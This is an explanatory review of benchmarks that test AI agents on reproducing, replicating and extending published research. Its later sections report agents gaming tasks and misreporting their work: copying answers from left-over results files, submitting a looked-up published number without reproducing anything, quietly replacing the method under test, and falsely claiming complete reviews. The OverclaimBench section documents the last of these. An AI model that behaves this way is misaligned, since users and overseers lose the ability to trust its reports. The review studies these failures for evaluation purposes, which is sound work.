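Princeton researchers released CORE-Bench in 2024 to test whether agents can reproduce results from 90 papers in computer science, medicine and the social sciences. They had checked that every paper's code worked. The leaderboard page, *CORE-Bench Hard*, describes the hardest of the benchmark's three levels as the closest to fully reproducing a paper. At this level, the agent gets the code, the data and a README file, but no instructions for setting up the software. It has to install the right packages, find and run the script that produces a given result, and answer a question, such as which study group had the highest median on a measure of heart shape. A program then compares the answer with the correct one.

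In 2024, the best agent used GPT-4o and solved about a fifth of the hard tasks. By 2026, the leading agents solved nearly all of them. For *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) read the agents' logs to understand the high scores. They found that 15 of the 45 hard tasks contained errors and 20 allowed shortcuts, such as copying the answer from a results file that the original researchers had left in the package. Weaker agents had rarely got far enough to encounter these faults.

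Claude Opus 4.6 solved all 39 tasks in the corrected benchmark, and several versions of OpenAI's agents solved 38. Scores were about as high on another 19 tasks, mostly from fields the benchmark had not covered, such as physics and engineering. So if a paper's code works, a good agent can almost always get it running and find the right number.

The choice of scaffold still mattered. GPT-5.4 solved 95% of the tasks in Codex but only 51% in CORE-Agent, the scaffold in which Opus 4.6 got its perfect score. In one of the CORE-Agent failures, GPT-5.4 could not find its data because of broken links in its folder. It could have repaired them, but instead it searched the web for the paper's published results and submitted a number from the wrong experiment. If it had copied the right number, a grader that compares only numbers would presumably have accepted it, even though the agent had reproduced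 nothing.

Nadgir and colleagues also ran a small randomised trial on results from 20 other papers. Five team members made 50 attempts, 25 with GPT-5.4 and 25 without AI. The attempts without AI took 2.11 times as long, and five of them hit the three-hour limit. In 19 of the attempts with GPT-5.4, the agent did all the work after a person had started it. This is good evidence that agents save time on this task, but not that their answers were right, because the team could check them only against the papers.

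### Writing the missing code

AutoExperiment makes reproduction harder by deleting parts of the code. Kim, Wilf and colleagues (2025), in *From Reproduction to Replication*, chose 85 important functions, averaging 26 lines each, from the code of four machine-learning papers that other researchers had already replicated. The agent gets the paper with its numerical results removed, the code with one or more of these functions deleted, and the command that runs the experiment. It passes if every result is within 5% of what the original code produces.

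With one function missing, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed 36.5% of the time. With two missing it passed 9.6%, and with five missing most models hardly ever passed. Most of this drop is to be expected, because each additional function is another chance to go wrong. If an agent has a 36.5% chance of getting each function right, independently of the others, its chance of getting two right is about 13%.

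OpenAI's PaperBench (2025) gives the agent the text of one of 20 machine-learning papers but no code, and the agent has to write and run the experiments itself. A single pass or fail would be uninformative for a job this large, so the benchmark breaks the papers down into 8,316 small requirements. A language model marks each one, and a program combines the marks into a score for each paper. ReplicationBench applies a similar idea to astrophysics.

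When PaperBench launched, the best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21%. It could have earned that score through partial marks on every paper without completing any, so 21% is not the share of papers it replicated. On ReplicationBench, the best models scored under 20%. The models in all three tests are now long out of date.

### Forty-eight social science papers

The best recent evidence on rebuilding a study from its description comes from economics and political science. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, used 48 papers whose results the Institute for Replication, a network of researchers who recheck published work, had fully reproduced from the original code. A competent agent therefore had a fair chance, at least if the paper explained its methods properly. The test had four steps:

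1. A language model wrote a description of the paper's methods with all the results removed, and made blank copies of its tables.
2. An agent received the description, the blank tables and the original data. It wrote new code to fill in the tables, without access to the paper or its code.
3. A program compared each number with the published one and gave it a grade. An A meant a difference of no more than 2%, and a B no more than 20%. A number with the wrong sign got an E.
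4. Another agent traced the discrepancies to their causes.

The blanking-out was necessary. In early versions of the test, agents that could see the published results often simply copied them.

The most important numbers in these tables are coefficients, which estimate how strongly one thing is related to another. Agents usually got the direction of the relationship right but often missed the exact size. Results for GPT-5.4 also depended heavily on the scaffold:

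| Scaffold for GPT-5.4 | Coefficients with the right sign | Coefficients within 2% | Time per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 91% | 43% | 35 minutes |
| Codex | 85% | 38% | 12 minutes |
| mini-SWE-agent | 78% | 21% | 8 minutes |

Always guessing "positive" would have got 68% of the signs right. In OpenCode, more than 80% of GPT-5.4's coefficients also fell within the original study's margin of error. However, these percentages leave out coefficients that the agent never produced, about a fifth of the total in OpenCode. Counting those as failures lowers the 91% to 74%, which is a little harsh because some authors had not supplied all of their data.

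Kohler and colleagues' most useful contribution is the fourth step, which traces errors to their source. When a number came out wrong, the tracing agent compared the original code, the new code, the paper and the description of its methods. It attributed the error to the agent that wrote the new code if that code did not follow the description, and to the model that wrote the description if the description left out something in the paper. It attributed the error to the paper if the paper did not match the original code or left out a detail that the code depended on. Missing data was a separate category.

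Gaps and mistakes in the papers caused the most discrepancies. In one study, for example, the data recorded political parties as code numbers, but the paper did not say which number meant the Democrats. Claude Code assumed it was 100, while GPT-5.4 in OpenCode correctly assumed 200. Errors by the agents were the second-largest source of discrepancies, and they made up a fairly small part of the total for the best agents.

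This example also shows that the division of blame is only approximate. Both agents faced the same gap, but only one made an error that the tracing agent could attribute to the paper. A careful human might have worked out the right code from the data, so some of the errors blamed on authors may reflect an agent's lack of care. The tracing agent was GPT-5.4, one of the models under test.

When the test was repeated on 20 of the papers, more than 80% of tables stayed within one grade across three runs, but about half of the coefficients changed by a statistically significant amount between runs. The grades don't reflect these changes because a B covers such a wide range. One run is therefore useful for checking whether a paper's main finding roughly follows from its data, but anyone who wants to claim that the paper contains a mistake should run the agent several times and then read the code.

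### Findings that do not replicate

All the papers in these tests had reproducible results. An agent that always confirmed a paper's findings would therefore do well, but it would be useless for checking research.

*ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem. It uses 39 claims from the social and behavioural sciences that human teams had already tested on new data. Twenty of the claims held up and 19 did not. The agent has to extract the claim and the methods from the paper, search the web for suitable new data, plan the analysis, run it and decide whether the claim holds up. If the agent doesn't find suitable data, it still gets the right data for the later steps.

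Before running anything, the agent must preregister its plan by writing down its hypothesis, data and method, as the human teams did. This prevents it from later choosing a test that makes the results look better. A language model grades the plan against the human team's, and also grades most of the other steps.

GPT-5 reached the same verdict as the human team on 30 of the 39 claims, or 77%. Answering that every claim had passed would have scored 51%. With so few claims, the true rate could plausibly be from about 62% to 87%. The older GPT-4o scored 62%, and GPT-5-mini did no better than chance.

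GPT-5 earned 95% of the marks for setting up and running the analysis, so most of its wrong verdicts probably had other causes. Nguyen and colleagues mention misread results, departures from the plan and small differences in the code. GPT-5 had much more trouble finding data. For the 19 claims that required a web search, it found at least one of the right sources 12 times and all of them only three times. Agents have improved since GPT-5, but these results are a reason not to treat code that runs as evidence of a correct conclusion.

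### Beating the authors' own code

Mang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *FrontierCS 2*, raised the standard from matching a paper to improving on it. They took code released with published papers and deleted the part that implemented each paper's main idea. The agent must write a replacement that works better than the original. The benchmark has 48 tasks in 13 areas of computer science, including databases, cryptography and robotics. Of these tasks, 47 come from 44 papers, not 48 as news reports have said, and the other is an original code-breaking challenge.

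The agent has five hours and no internet access, so it cannot download the missing code. It can submit a version at any time and get a score on a set of practice cases. Most tasks allow 20 to 100 scored attempts, but some of the expensive ones allow only three. At the end, the agent chooses one version, and a separate system tests it on a set of cases, including some the agent has never seen. To pass, the version must meet the target on every measure in every case.

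One task concerns a method for generating video faster. To beat the authors, the agent's code must take at most 96% of the time that their code takes, while three measures of picture quality stay within a narrow margin of the authors' results. The agent can therefore pass with slightly worse pictures, but not with a large loss of quality.

Claude Opus 5.5 passed 28 of the 48 tasks (58%), and each of the other 11 agents in the paper passed fewer than half. Every agent failed the same 16 tasks, so other agents passed only four tasks that Opus 5.5 did not. Each agent tried each task once. If the tasks were a random sample of similar problems, the margin of error on the 58% would be about 14 percentage points.

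The public leaderboard has changed since then. In December, *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon had each passed 26 tests, Claude Sonnet 5.5 had passed 24 and GPT-6 Astra 22. No other model had passed more than 11. Argon was also in the original paper, where it passed at most 23. Two of its runs there counted as failures because Google's service refused them, but that explains a gain of only two. The rest of the gain is unexplained, so the order of the leading models deserves little weight.

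Some of the solutions contain real ideas. In one task, a user looks up an entry in a database without the server learning which entry it was. The paper's system sends back many values that the user rarely needs. Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 replaced them with two checksums, a technique that some disk arrays use to recover lost data. According to Faisal, this made each lookup 27% smaller.

Mang and colleagues discovered this only by reading the code. Most agents passed the task, and GPT-6.1 Sol got a slightly higher score than Muse Wonder with a much smaller saving. The scoring also missed a weakness in Opus 5.5's circuit for deciding which packet of data a network switch sends next. The circuit got the top score and was the fastest, but it was also the largest of the three that passed, and it could not handle queues as large as the original was designed for.

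Because every measure must pass, an agent can also do good work and still fail. On the video task, GPT-6 Astra corrected a bias in the paper's method. Its videos took less time to make than the paper's in every test and were more accurate on average, but two clips failed on picture quality.

Faisal concludes that agents already work at the level of researchers on this kind of task. The results do not quite show that, because nobody gave human researchers the same five hours and targets. The authors wrote their code to demonstrate an idea, and many had little reason to keep tuning it once the paper was finished, whereas the agents' only task was to beat it. Some of the papers are also old (one is from 2008), so a model's training data may have included later improvements. But remembering the authors' code would not be enough, because the target is to run faster than it. For engineers who want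 better performance from existing research code, 28 successes for about $1,400 in model fees and computing is impressive however agents compare with people.

### When success is a single number

Several other results support the view that agents can match or beat experts at improving one measurable quantity. In the NanoGPT Speedrun, the training contest in which Prime Intellect's agents beat the human baseline, an agent can try an idea, measure the training time and keep whatever helps. The baseline was already strong because people had competed at this for a long time.

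PostTrainBench measures how well an agent can improve an open model by training it further. Import AI (2026) reported that the highest score rose from 9.9% in September 2025, with Claude Sonnet 4.5, to 44.7% in August 2026. The later score came from Locus, a system that the company Intology built around Claude Opus 5. Opus 5 scored 34.1% without Locus. The benchmark's creators verified the result and checked for cheating, so it is stronger evidence than most company announcements.

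With more computing power, Locus also produced models that "collectively" beat the official version of Qwen3-1.7B, a small model that human experts had tuned. If "collectively" means that several specialised models beat one general-purpose model, the result is less surprising than it sounds.

EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions on 86 of 100 Scientific Coding Tasks* (December 2026) reported another set of tests, in which agents had up to 12 hours to improve a working program. Opus 5.5 did much better on these tests than on FrontierCS 2. One likely reason is that it started from a working program, but the short news report does not give enough detail to compare the two sets of tests.

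### One success in fifteen

Agents did far worse in *ResearchGym*, which has a similar design. Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) took five machine-learning papers that had received special recognition at conferences in 2025 and removed each paper's new method from its code. They left in the older methods that the authors had compared it with, and the agent had to beat the strongest of these. This is a lower bar than in FrontierCS 2, where the agent has to beat the authors' own method.

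On ResearchGym, an agent using GPT-5 tried each task three times and succeeded once in 15 attempts. That success, in a task about explaining a model's predictions from data collected over time, also beat the published solution. The paper reports two versions of the main measure. The agent scored 0.589 on the first, above the published solution's 0.463, but its 0.525 on the second was below both the published solution's 0.602 and the older method's 0.573. ResearchGym counted the attempt as a success because it averages the two scores, but the attempt would have failed under the rules of FrontierCS 2.

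GPT-5.2-Codex in Codex came close to the published result on two tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code on one, but neither beat the older method on any task's main measure.

Garikaparthi and colleagues also tested whether the GPT-5 agent lacked good ideas or could not carry them out. They told it the central idea of each missing method, without the details. It still fell short of the older methods. In one case it described the idea correctly in its plan, but its program never generated any of the data the method needed. More time and money did not help either, as progress usually stopped after about nine hours.

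All of these models date from 2025, so the results are weak evidence about Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra. Progress since then probably explains much of the difference between one success in 15 and 28 in 48. Differences between the tasks may also explain some of it. Many tasks in FrontierCS 2 involve making a program faster, which an agent can check in minutes, while in ResearchGym an agent often has to train a model before it learns whether an idea works.

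### What the published paper gives away

An agent that starts from a finished paper does not have to choose the question. In FrontierCS 2, the deleted functions still have their names, the rest of the program still calls them, and the agent may edit only the files that contained them. The agent therefore knows exactly where an improvement is possible, which the original researchers had to find out. Somebody has also decided what to measure and which cases matter. And because the paper exists, the agent can be fairly sure the problem has a solution.

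Researchers usually don't know in advance whether an idea will work. Many ideas fail, and researchers have to decide whether to fix an idea, abandon it or report that it does not work. Benchmarks built from successful papers leave out failed projects. ReplicatorBench includes claims that failed to replicate, but the agent still receives the claim and a definition of success.

Judging by the ResearchGym logs, the older agents seem to have been bad at telling whether their jobs had failed. One kept checking a training job for more than ten minutes, sending over 55 messages, without detecting that it had stalled. Another treated its three jobs as failed because their logs were empty, and cancelled them all after 52 minutes. The agents also rarely changed their approach. In more than 20 attempts at one task, they used the same basic method every time but gave it different names.

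This weakness does less harm when the agent gets a score after every attempt, because it can see when a change has made things worse. Open-ended research offers no such score. In the CRUX study, experts rejected the papers that newer agents wrote. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) concludes that it cannot yet, based on early evidence from InnovationEval, a test by Epoch AI. Shadow evaluations give an agent only the research question of an unpublished paper, so they test more of the judgment that a published paper's code would reveal.

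## Can agents carry out new research that experts accept?

Developers have mostly supported their claims that agents can do new research by getting AI-written papers through peer review, in which volunteers judge papers submitted to a conference. Several have passed, but agents have done much worse when graders knew the question well or checked the work against its code and logs.

### The first AI Scientist

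In 2024, Sakana AI released the AI Scientist, a system intended to automate research from the first idea to the finished paper for about $15 per paper. The code was public, so Beel, Kan and Baumgart ran it themselves for *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* (2025).

The evaluators gave The AI Scientist the goal of reducing the energy use of recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products. They first had to supply two ideas and write a working experiment for it to modify, which took about 15 hours. The AI Scientist added ten ideas and labelled all 12 as new. Several were already well known, but the system mislabelled them because its novelty check was little more than a keyword search.

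Five of the 12 experiments never ran because of coding errors. The other seven led to papers, four of which contained wrong or invented numbers. In one experiment, the AI Scientist was supposed to test a model on two, three, four and five portions of the data to see how few would be enough, but it used two every time. It also failed to rerun the standard method and reported that the shortcut gave better results, which Beel and colleagues say is impossible by design.

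This was a small test with one topic, one dataset and a version of GPT-4o from May 2024, so it is weak evidence about current agents. Beel and colleagues were also impressed that a complete paper cost about $6 and took about three and a half hours of human work. They compared its quality to the work of an unmotivated undergraduate rushing to meet a deadline.

### From forty ideas to one accepted paper

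Sakana's next version, AI Scientist-v2, does not need a person to write the starting code. It tries many versions of an experiment in parallel and develops the most promising ones. It wrote the three manuscripts that Sakana submitted to an ICLR workshop in 2025.

In *The AI Scientist-v2*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) describe two important selections made by people. The team chose three of the roughly 40 ideas the system generated. The system then ran each idea several times, and the team submitted the best manuscript from each set. Nobody edited the code, results or text. The team wanted to know whether the system could get at least one paper accepted, and left for later how often it could do so.

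The workshop's standard was not very high. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that it accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. At that rate, about two of three typical submissions would have been accepted, and one of Sakana's three was. The workshop also specialises in ideas that work less well than hoped, which suited the successful paper because it reported that a proposed training method did not help.

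The three reviewers gave the paper 6, 7 and 6 out of 10. They made reasonable criticisms, such as that it tested only one type of model. Sakana's team inspected the code and found about 57% overlap between the training and test data, a worse problem because a model could do well partly by remembering answers. Neither of the two reviews the team published mentions the overlap. The team concluded that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference.

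Zochi, a system from the company Intology, passed a harder test. Intology's *Zochi Publishes a Paper* announced that ACL, a leading conference on language processing, had accepted Zochi's paper for its main proceedings. In 2025, ACL accepted 1,700 of more than 8,300 submissions, about one in five. Intology reports that the paper's final score put it in the top 8.2%, and that the company submitted no other papers.

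People chose Zochi's general topic, which was new ways to get chatbots to break their safety rules. They also made the figures, checked the code and results, corrected small errors and wrote the replies to reviewers, which can affect the decision. The topic suited an agent because a program can measure how often an attack works and keep trying to raise that number. Of the acceptances described here, Zochi's is the best evidence that an agent can produce publishable work, but it is only one paper, on a task that a program can easily score.

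Developers have not always asked permission for these experiments. Sakana got consent from ICLR's leaders and reviewers, but Intology and another company, Autoscience, submitted AI-generated workshop papers to ICLR without telling its leaders, according to TechCrunch's *Academics accuse AI startups of co-opting peer review for publicity* (2025).

### How much an acceptance proves

Peer review is too inconsistent for one acceptance to prove much. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, had two separate committees review the same papers. According to a summary by Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again.

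Lu and colleagues give figures from the 2021 experiment, in which one committee accepted 17% of the papers that the other rejected. If a developer submitted ten papers, each with a 17% chance of acceptance, the chance that at least one would get in is 1 − 0.83¹⁰, or about 84%. A really bad paper would have less than a 17% chance, since many rejected papers are borderline. But developers can easily produce large numbers of papers at a few dollars each, and they don't have to disclose the rejections.

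Reviewers are also under growing pressure. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports that ICLR received nearly 20,000 submissions for its 2026 conference and that one author suspected AI had written some of the reviews.

Lu and colleagues used Sakana's own automated reviewer to show that the AI Scientist's papers get better with newer models. They found that it predicted ICLR's decisions about as well as one NeurIPS committee predicted another's on the same papers. However, it accepted 52% of the 2025 papers that ICLR had rejected. The AI Scientist's papers may be improving, but a high score from this reviewer is weak evidence that a paper is good.

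### Four attempts, three failures

Developers show much more clearly what agents can do when they report every attempt, as Trehan and Chopra (2026) did in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to generate ideas and plan experiments, and Anthropic's Claude Code to run the experiments and write the papers. People selected four ideas after consulting the researchers whose papers had inspired those ideas. Three of the four attempts failed.

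One of the failed attempts was meant to combine a model that predicts how its surroundings will change with a particular planning method. The training run was only 1% complete when it hit a time limit. The agent responded by replacing the planning method with a simpler, standard one, so the experiment no longer tested the idea. Trehan and Chopra call this implementation drift and saw it in all three failed attempts.

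The agents also had trouble recognising when a result was meaningless. In one case they went on to test a hypothesis even though the existing method they were comparing against was performing 95% below its established level, so any improvement over it would have proved nothing. The agents often declared success anyway, partly because they relied on their own summaries instead of the raw results.

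The fourth attempt produced a paper showing that a technique for detecting invented answers does not reliably detect attempts to bypass a chatbot's safety rules. Agents4Science, an experimental conference that required an AI as first author, accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions, including this paper. Three of the paper's four reviewers were AI systems. The human reviewer considered it sound but limited, and gave it a borderline score.

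This paper and the AI Scientist-v2's accepted paper both report that an idea does not work. Negative results are useful if the idea had a fair test, but a reviewer with a few hours may not be able to tell whether it did.

### Two questions from unpublished papers

Kirgis and colleagues designed shadow evaluations to scrutinize agents' research more closely, and published the first two in August 2026. Each question came from a paper that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public, so the agent could not look up the answer. The graders had spent months on the same question.

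The first question, called Personas, was whether researchers can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control each one by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The second concerned TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. It can become less accurate without warning when new data differ from the examples it was given. The agent had to design an alarm that would go off when accuracy fell, but not when the data changed in ways that didn't reduce accuracy.

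The authors helped set the budgets and gave no hints about promising approaches. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, including a one-day extension, and $3,000 of model use for each question. It could create other agents to help and get criticism from four AI reviewers. Three were outside services, and Kirgis and colleagues set up the fourth, which saw only the finished paper. People stepped in only to fix a fault in the OpenClaw scaffold, extend the deadline and ask for more readable drafts.

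An author of each original paper then graded the agent's work as a conference submission:

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |
| Grader's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, who graded the Personas paper, objected that its main measure might be circular. The agent had trained the model on text typical of a trait, such as formality, and then measured the trait by counting words typical of it. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, who graded the TabPFN paper, thought its proposed alarm largely copied existing methods.

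The agents were much better at engineering than at research. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and used hundreds of hours of GPU time. When four rented machines kept crashing, the agent found that a system directory was missing and fixed the problem. Before the runs, nine of 11 collaborators predicted that the agents would hit errors they could not resolve, but the only such error was the fault in OpenClaw.

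Both graders also thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and resembled their own early ideas. Africa found one result interesting. Earlier research had shown that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it misbehave much more widely, but the agent found that training on only the style of such answers did not have this effect.

### Where the research went wrong

One of the five recurring failures in the logs was poor judgment about what publishable research requires. The Personas agent picked five traits by hand (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical) and based its main claims on them. According to Africa, the results did not hold when the agent expanded the list to ten. Africa suggested that a more careful researcher might have started from an established set of traits.

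The agents also responded to criticism without much creativity, usually dealing with serious objections by narrowing a claim or adding a caveat. The TabPFN agent revised its paper ten times, and its AI reviewers recommended a weak rejection each time. The AI reviewers raised many of the objections that human graders later raised. By the end, one AI reviewer was complaining that the Personas agent had spent 40 lines of its paper arguing with imaginary reviewers.

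Third, agents failed to go back and try something different. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, using small experiments. It had more than 100 hours left, but instead of trying a new approach, it wrote a paper arguing that TabPFN's internal workings offered no advantage for this kind of alarm. The Personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours.

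Both agents were bad at managing time and money, although they could check their budgets at any time. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again.

Finally, the agents lost track of their instructions. Both papers ran a page over the nine-page limit, which would have been enough for NeurIPS to reject them without review. One agent never used the paid review it had been told to get.

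Repeating the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex produced most of the same failures, but the budget problem was reversed. The agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, with almost 100 hours left. It had spent most of the money trying out ideas, so it could not afford a large enough test of the one it chose. It improved on Opus 4.8 in one respect, by finding and using data that had changed in the real world, whereas Opus 4.8 had relied almost entirely on artificial changes.

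### How far to trust the two rejections

Two papers are too few to show how often agents fail at open-ended research. Both research questions were also ambitious, and agents might do better on research that slightly extends earlier work.

The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own answers to the same questions, which may have influenced them. Africa told the team privately that the agent's paper missed the point of the original, a complaint that an ordinary reviewer could not have made. Both graders are also co-authors of the study. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that the study's core team includes people known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit.

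Bias alone probably doesn't explain the rejections. The AI reviewer that Kirgis and colleagues set up had not worked on either question, and it never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds. One outside AI service recommended accepting early drafts, but the other two were much more critical. Non-experts can also confirm some of the faults, such as the page count and the lack of graphs in the main text of the Personas paper.

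A more serious gap is that no person attempted the same task under the same conditions. The original authors had months and used far more computing power, and a good doctoral student might also fail to write an acceptable paper in six days. But the agents did not use all the resources they had, and the graders objected mainly to their choices, so a shortage of time or money is a poor explanation for the agents' results. The rules also required the agents to write a paper even after their ideas had failed.

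The other limitation is that developers have since released several stronger models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was already available, but the company had restricted its ability to do advanced AI research. Kirgis and colleagues planned to run GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5 on more papers, but no results seem to have appeared yet.

### Fifteen questions from working scientists

Another benchmark has tested newer models on more questions. For *Into the Unknown* (2026), Lee, Kim and colleagues asked ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, to propose follow-ups to their own papers, and collected 15 proposals in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. One proposal is to find out how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its answer becomes wrong. As far as the scientists knew, nobody had published any of this work.

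Each scientist also listed the conditions that a successful paper must meet. An AI system turned these into detailed checklists, which the scientists corrected. The agent gets the original paper, its code and data, and all the conditions, and has to produce a new paper with code and logs. It has internet access and no time limit. When it stops, the system restarts it up to five times to check and improve its work.

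A submission must pass three tests:

1. **Integrity.** The paper's claims match its code and logs, and nothing is invented.
2. **Completeness.** All the required files and records are there.
3. **Sufficiency.** The work meets the scientist's conditions for success.

Nine agents made 135 submissions, and none passed all three tests. Only 21 passed the integrity test. The table shows the six strongest agents:

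| Model | Integrity conditions met | Other conditions met | Papers that passed integrity (out of 15) | Papers that met at least 90% of the success conditions (out of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.8% | 83.6% | 11 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 80.0% | 4 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.7% | 74.9% | 6 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 66.5% | 71.0% | 0 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.5% | 66.8% | 0 | 0 |
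| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.3% | 60.2% | 0 | 0 |

The pass rate of zero understates how well the agents did. A submission fails if it misses a single condition, and 128 of the 135 lacked some required file or record, such as a time-stamped plan. Many published papers would probably fail for the same reason. No human scientists attempted the tasks, so there is no human pass rate for comparison. The agents met most of the individual conditions, and the newest models did best.

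Some submissions had problems besides missing paperwork. In 90, the paper did not match its code, and in 85, the reported numbers contradicted the evidence. 83 missed scientific targets that the scientist had set. These categories overlap, but each fault would matter to someone who wanted to use the results.

GPT-6 Astra, rather than a scientist, graded each submission four times, and a condition counted as met if at least three of the four judgments agreed that it was. GPT-6 Astra was also one of the nine agents and came first, so its lead may partly reflect favouritism towards its own work. But it failed all 15 of its own papers, so favouritism cannot explain the main result.

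Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 submissions and found that agents had checked their own work too leniently in 58. Claude Fable 5, for instance, planned to test four mathematical functions at each of two settings, but then wrote a program that ran them at only one. It built its checklist from that program instead of the original plan. The checklist marked all 41 runs as complete, although the agent had never scheduled four of the planned ones.

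In 34 of the 64 cases, the agent noticed that it had missed a requirement but documented the problem or accepted a worse solution instead of fixing it. GPT-5.6 Sol developed a method that did worse than the existing one on all three new materials it tried, acknowledged this, and went on to write the paper. The agents in the shadow evaluations behaved similarly. Because two separate teams found the same weakness using different questions and graders, it is less likely to be a result of either team's study design.

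### Why mathematics is different

AI has been far more successful in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Trehan and Chopra quote the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who thought in 2025 that a language model was not yet likely to come up with the main idea for solving a difficult problem. By the end of 2026, AI systems had settled several famous open problems in both fields, some with computer-checked proofs. These results are new research, so a general inability to have original ideas is a poor explanation for the failures in other fields.

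A better explanation may be that a proof can be checked completely. A proof checker is a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language. As long as the formal statement matches what mathematicians meant, it doesn't matter who wrote the proof or how many attempts failed first. An agent with a 1% chance of proving a statement on each independent attempt has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 attempts, and the checker will identify the proof that works.

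Repeated attempts can produce false findings in an experimental field. If an agent tests 300 useless ideas using the usual statistical standard, which lets through 5% of ideas that have no effect, about 15 will appear to work. If the agent writes up the most impressive one, its code may run and its numbers may be accurate, but its conclusion will be wrong. To catch the error, someone has to notice that the agent tried 299 other ideas or repeat the experiment with new data.

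No program can judge research reliably yet. The AI reviewers in the shadow evaluations identified many of the real faults, which suggests they could eventually help train better research agents. But Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers reviewed were bad, so the results cannot show whether the reviewers would recognise a good one.

Mathematicians also often start with a precise statement that others have already judged important. The TabPFN agent had a clear goal, but it had to decide which data would make a fair test and how much evidence would justify abandoning an approach. Such questions can't be settled with a proof checker. The models METR tested had similar trouble with tasks that required judgment.

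Published work may not teach agents much about these decisions. Trehan and Chopra cite the mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, who observed in 2025 that models were overconfident about existing methods and that mathematical papers rarely explain why an obvious approach fails. Papers in other fields also leave out most failed attempts. In mathematics, an agent can partly make up for this by trying an approach and finding that the proof does not work. A failed experiment is harder to interpret, because the idea may be wrong, the code may have a bug, or the test may be too small.

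The success in mathematics is therefore most likely to carry over to research where a program can measure progress, such as making code faster or improving a model's score. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge they do not know how much of AI development can be measured this way. If most of it can, agents could speed up AI development considerably even if they remain bad at open-ended research.

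## Do agents report their own failures, and do they game the tests?

After hours of work, an agent usually gives its user a short report. Few users will compare that report with a log of every command, so a false report can hide unfinished work. Test scores don't depend on what an agent reports, but agents can sometimes pass a test without solving the problem.

### Comparing the report with the log

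*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tests agents' reports with OverclaimBench, a set of five review jobs. Two jobs are to look for security problems, one in a billing service and the other in a cloud system. The others are to decide whether a payments program is ready for release, check a collection of mathematical proofs, and plan a software team's next few weeks from its backlog. Each job involves 100 to 519 files, few enough for the models to take in at once. Smyth and colleagues planted one to four defects in each job, such as a backup program that fails while reporting success.

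They checked each report in three steps:

1. For every file, a program finds the lines that appear in no other file.
2. It searches the log for those lines. A file counts as opened if at least one of them reached the model.
3. Claude Opus 4.8 reads the agent's report alongside the list of unopened files. It decides whether the agent claimed a complete review, failed to mention the gap or admitted it.

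This method doesn't require guessing an agent's intent or judging the quality of its review. If an agent claims to have read all 240 proofs but no line from 30 of them reached the model, the claim is false, whether the agent was deceptive or just lost count. Evaluators only have to judge what the agent claimed in its report, and Smyth and colleagues made that easier by asking agents to describe the scope of their review.

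They ran 12 models, 20 times on each job. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three jobs that involved code, which left 1,140 runs. In 67.9% of them, the agent left at least one file unopened. Of these incomplete reviews, 80.4% were misleading: 52.8% falsely claimed to be complete and 27.5% did not mention the gap. The eight commercial models differed a good deal:

| Model | Runs that opened every file | Incomplete reviews: false claim | Incomplete reviews: gap not mentioned | Incomplete reviews: gap admitted |
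|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 64% | 19% | 17% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22% | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18% | 34% | 56% | 10% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18% | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (two jobs) | 0% | 55% | 30% | 15% |

Claude Opus 5 admitted gaps most often, but it still made a false claim in most of its incomplete reviews. Grok 4.6 rarely made a false claim, but it usually did not mention the gap. A cautious user might ask what the agent had read if it did not say, but would have less reason to ask after an explicit claim.

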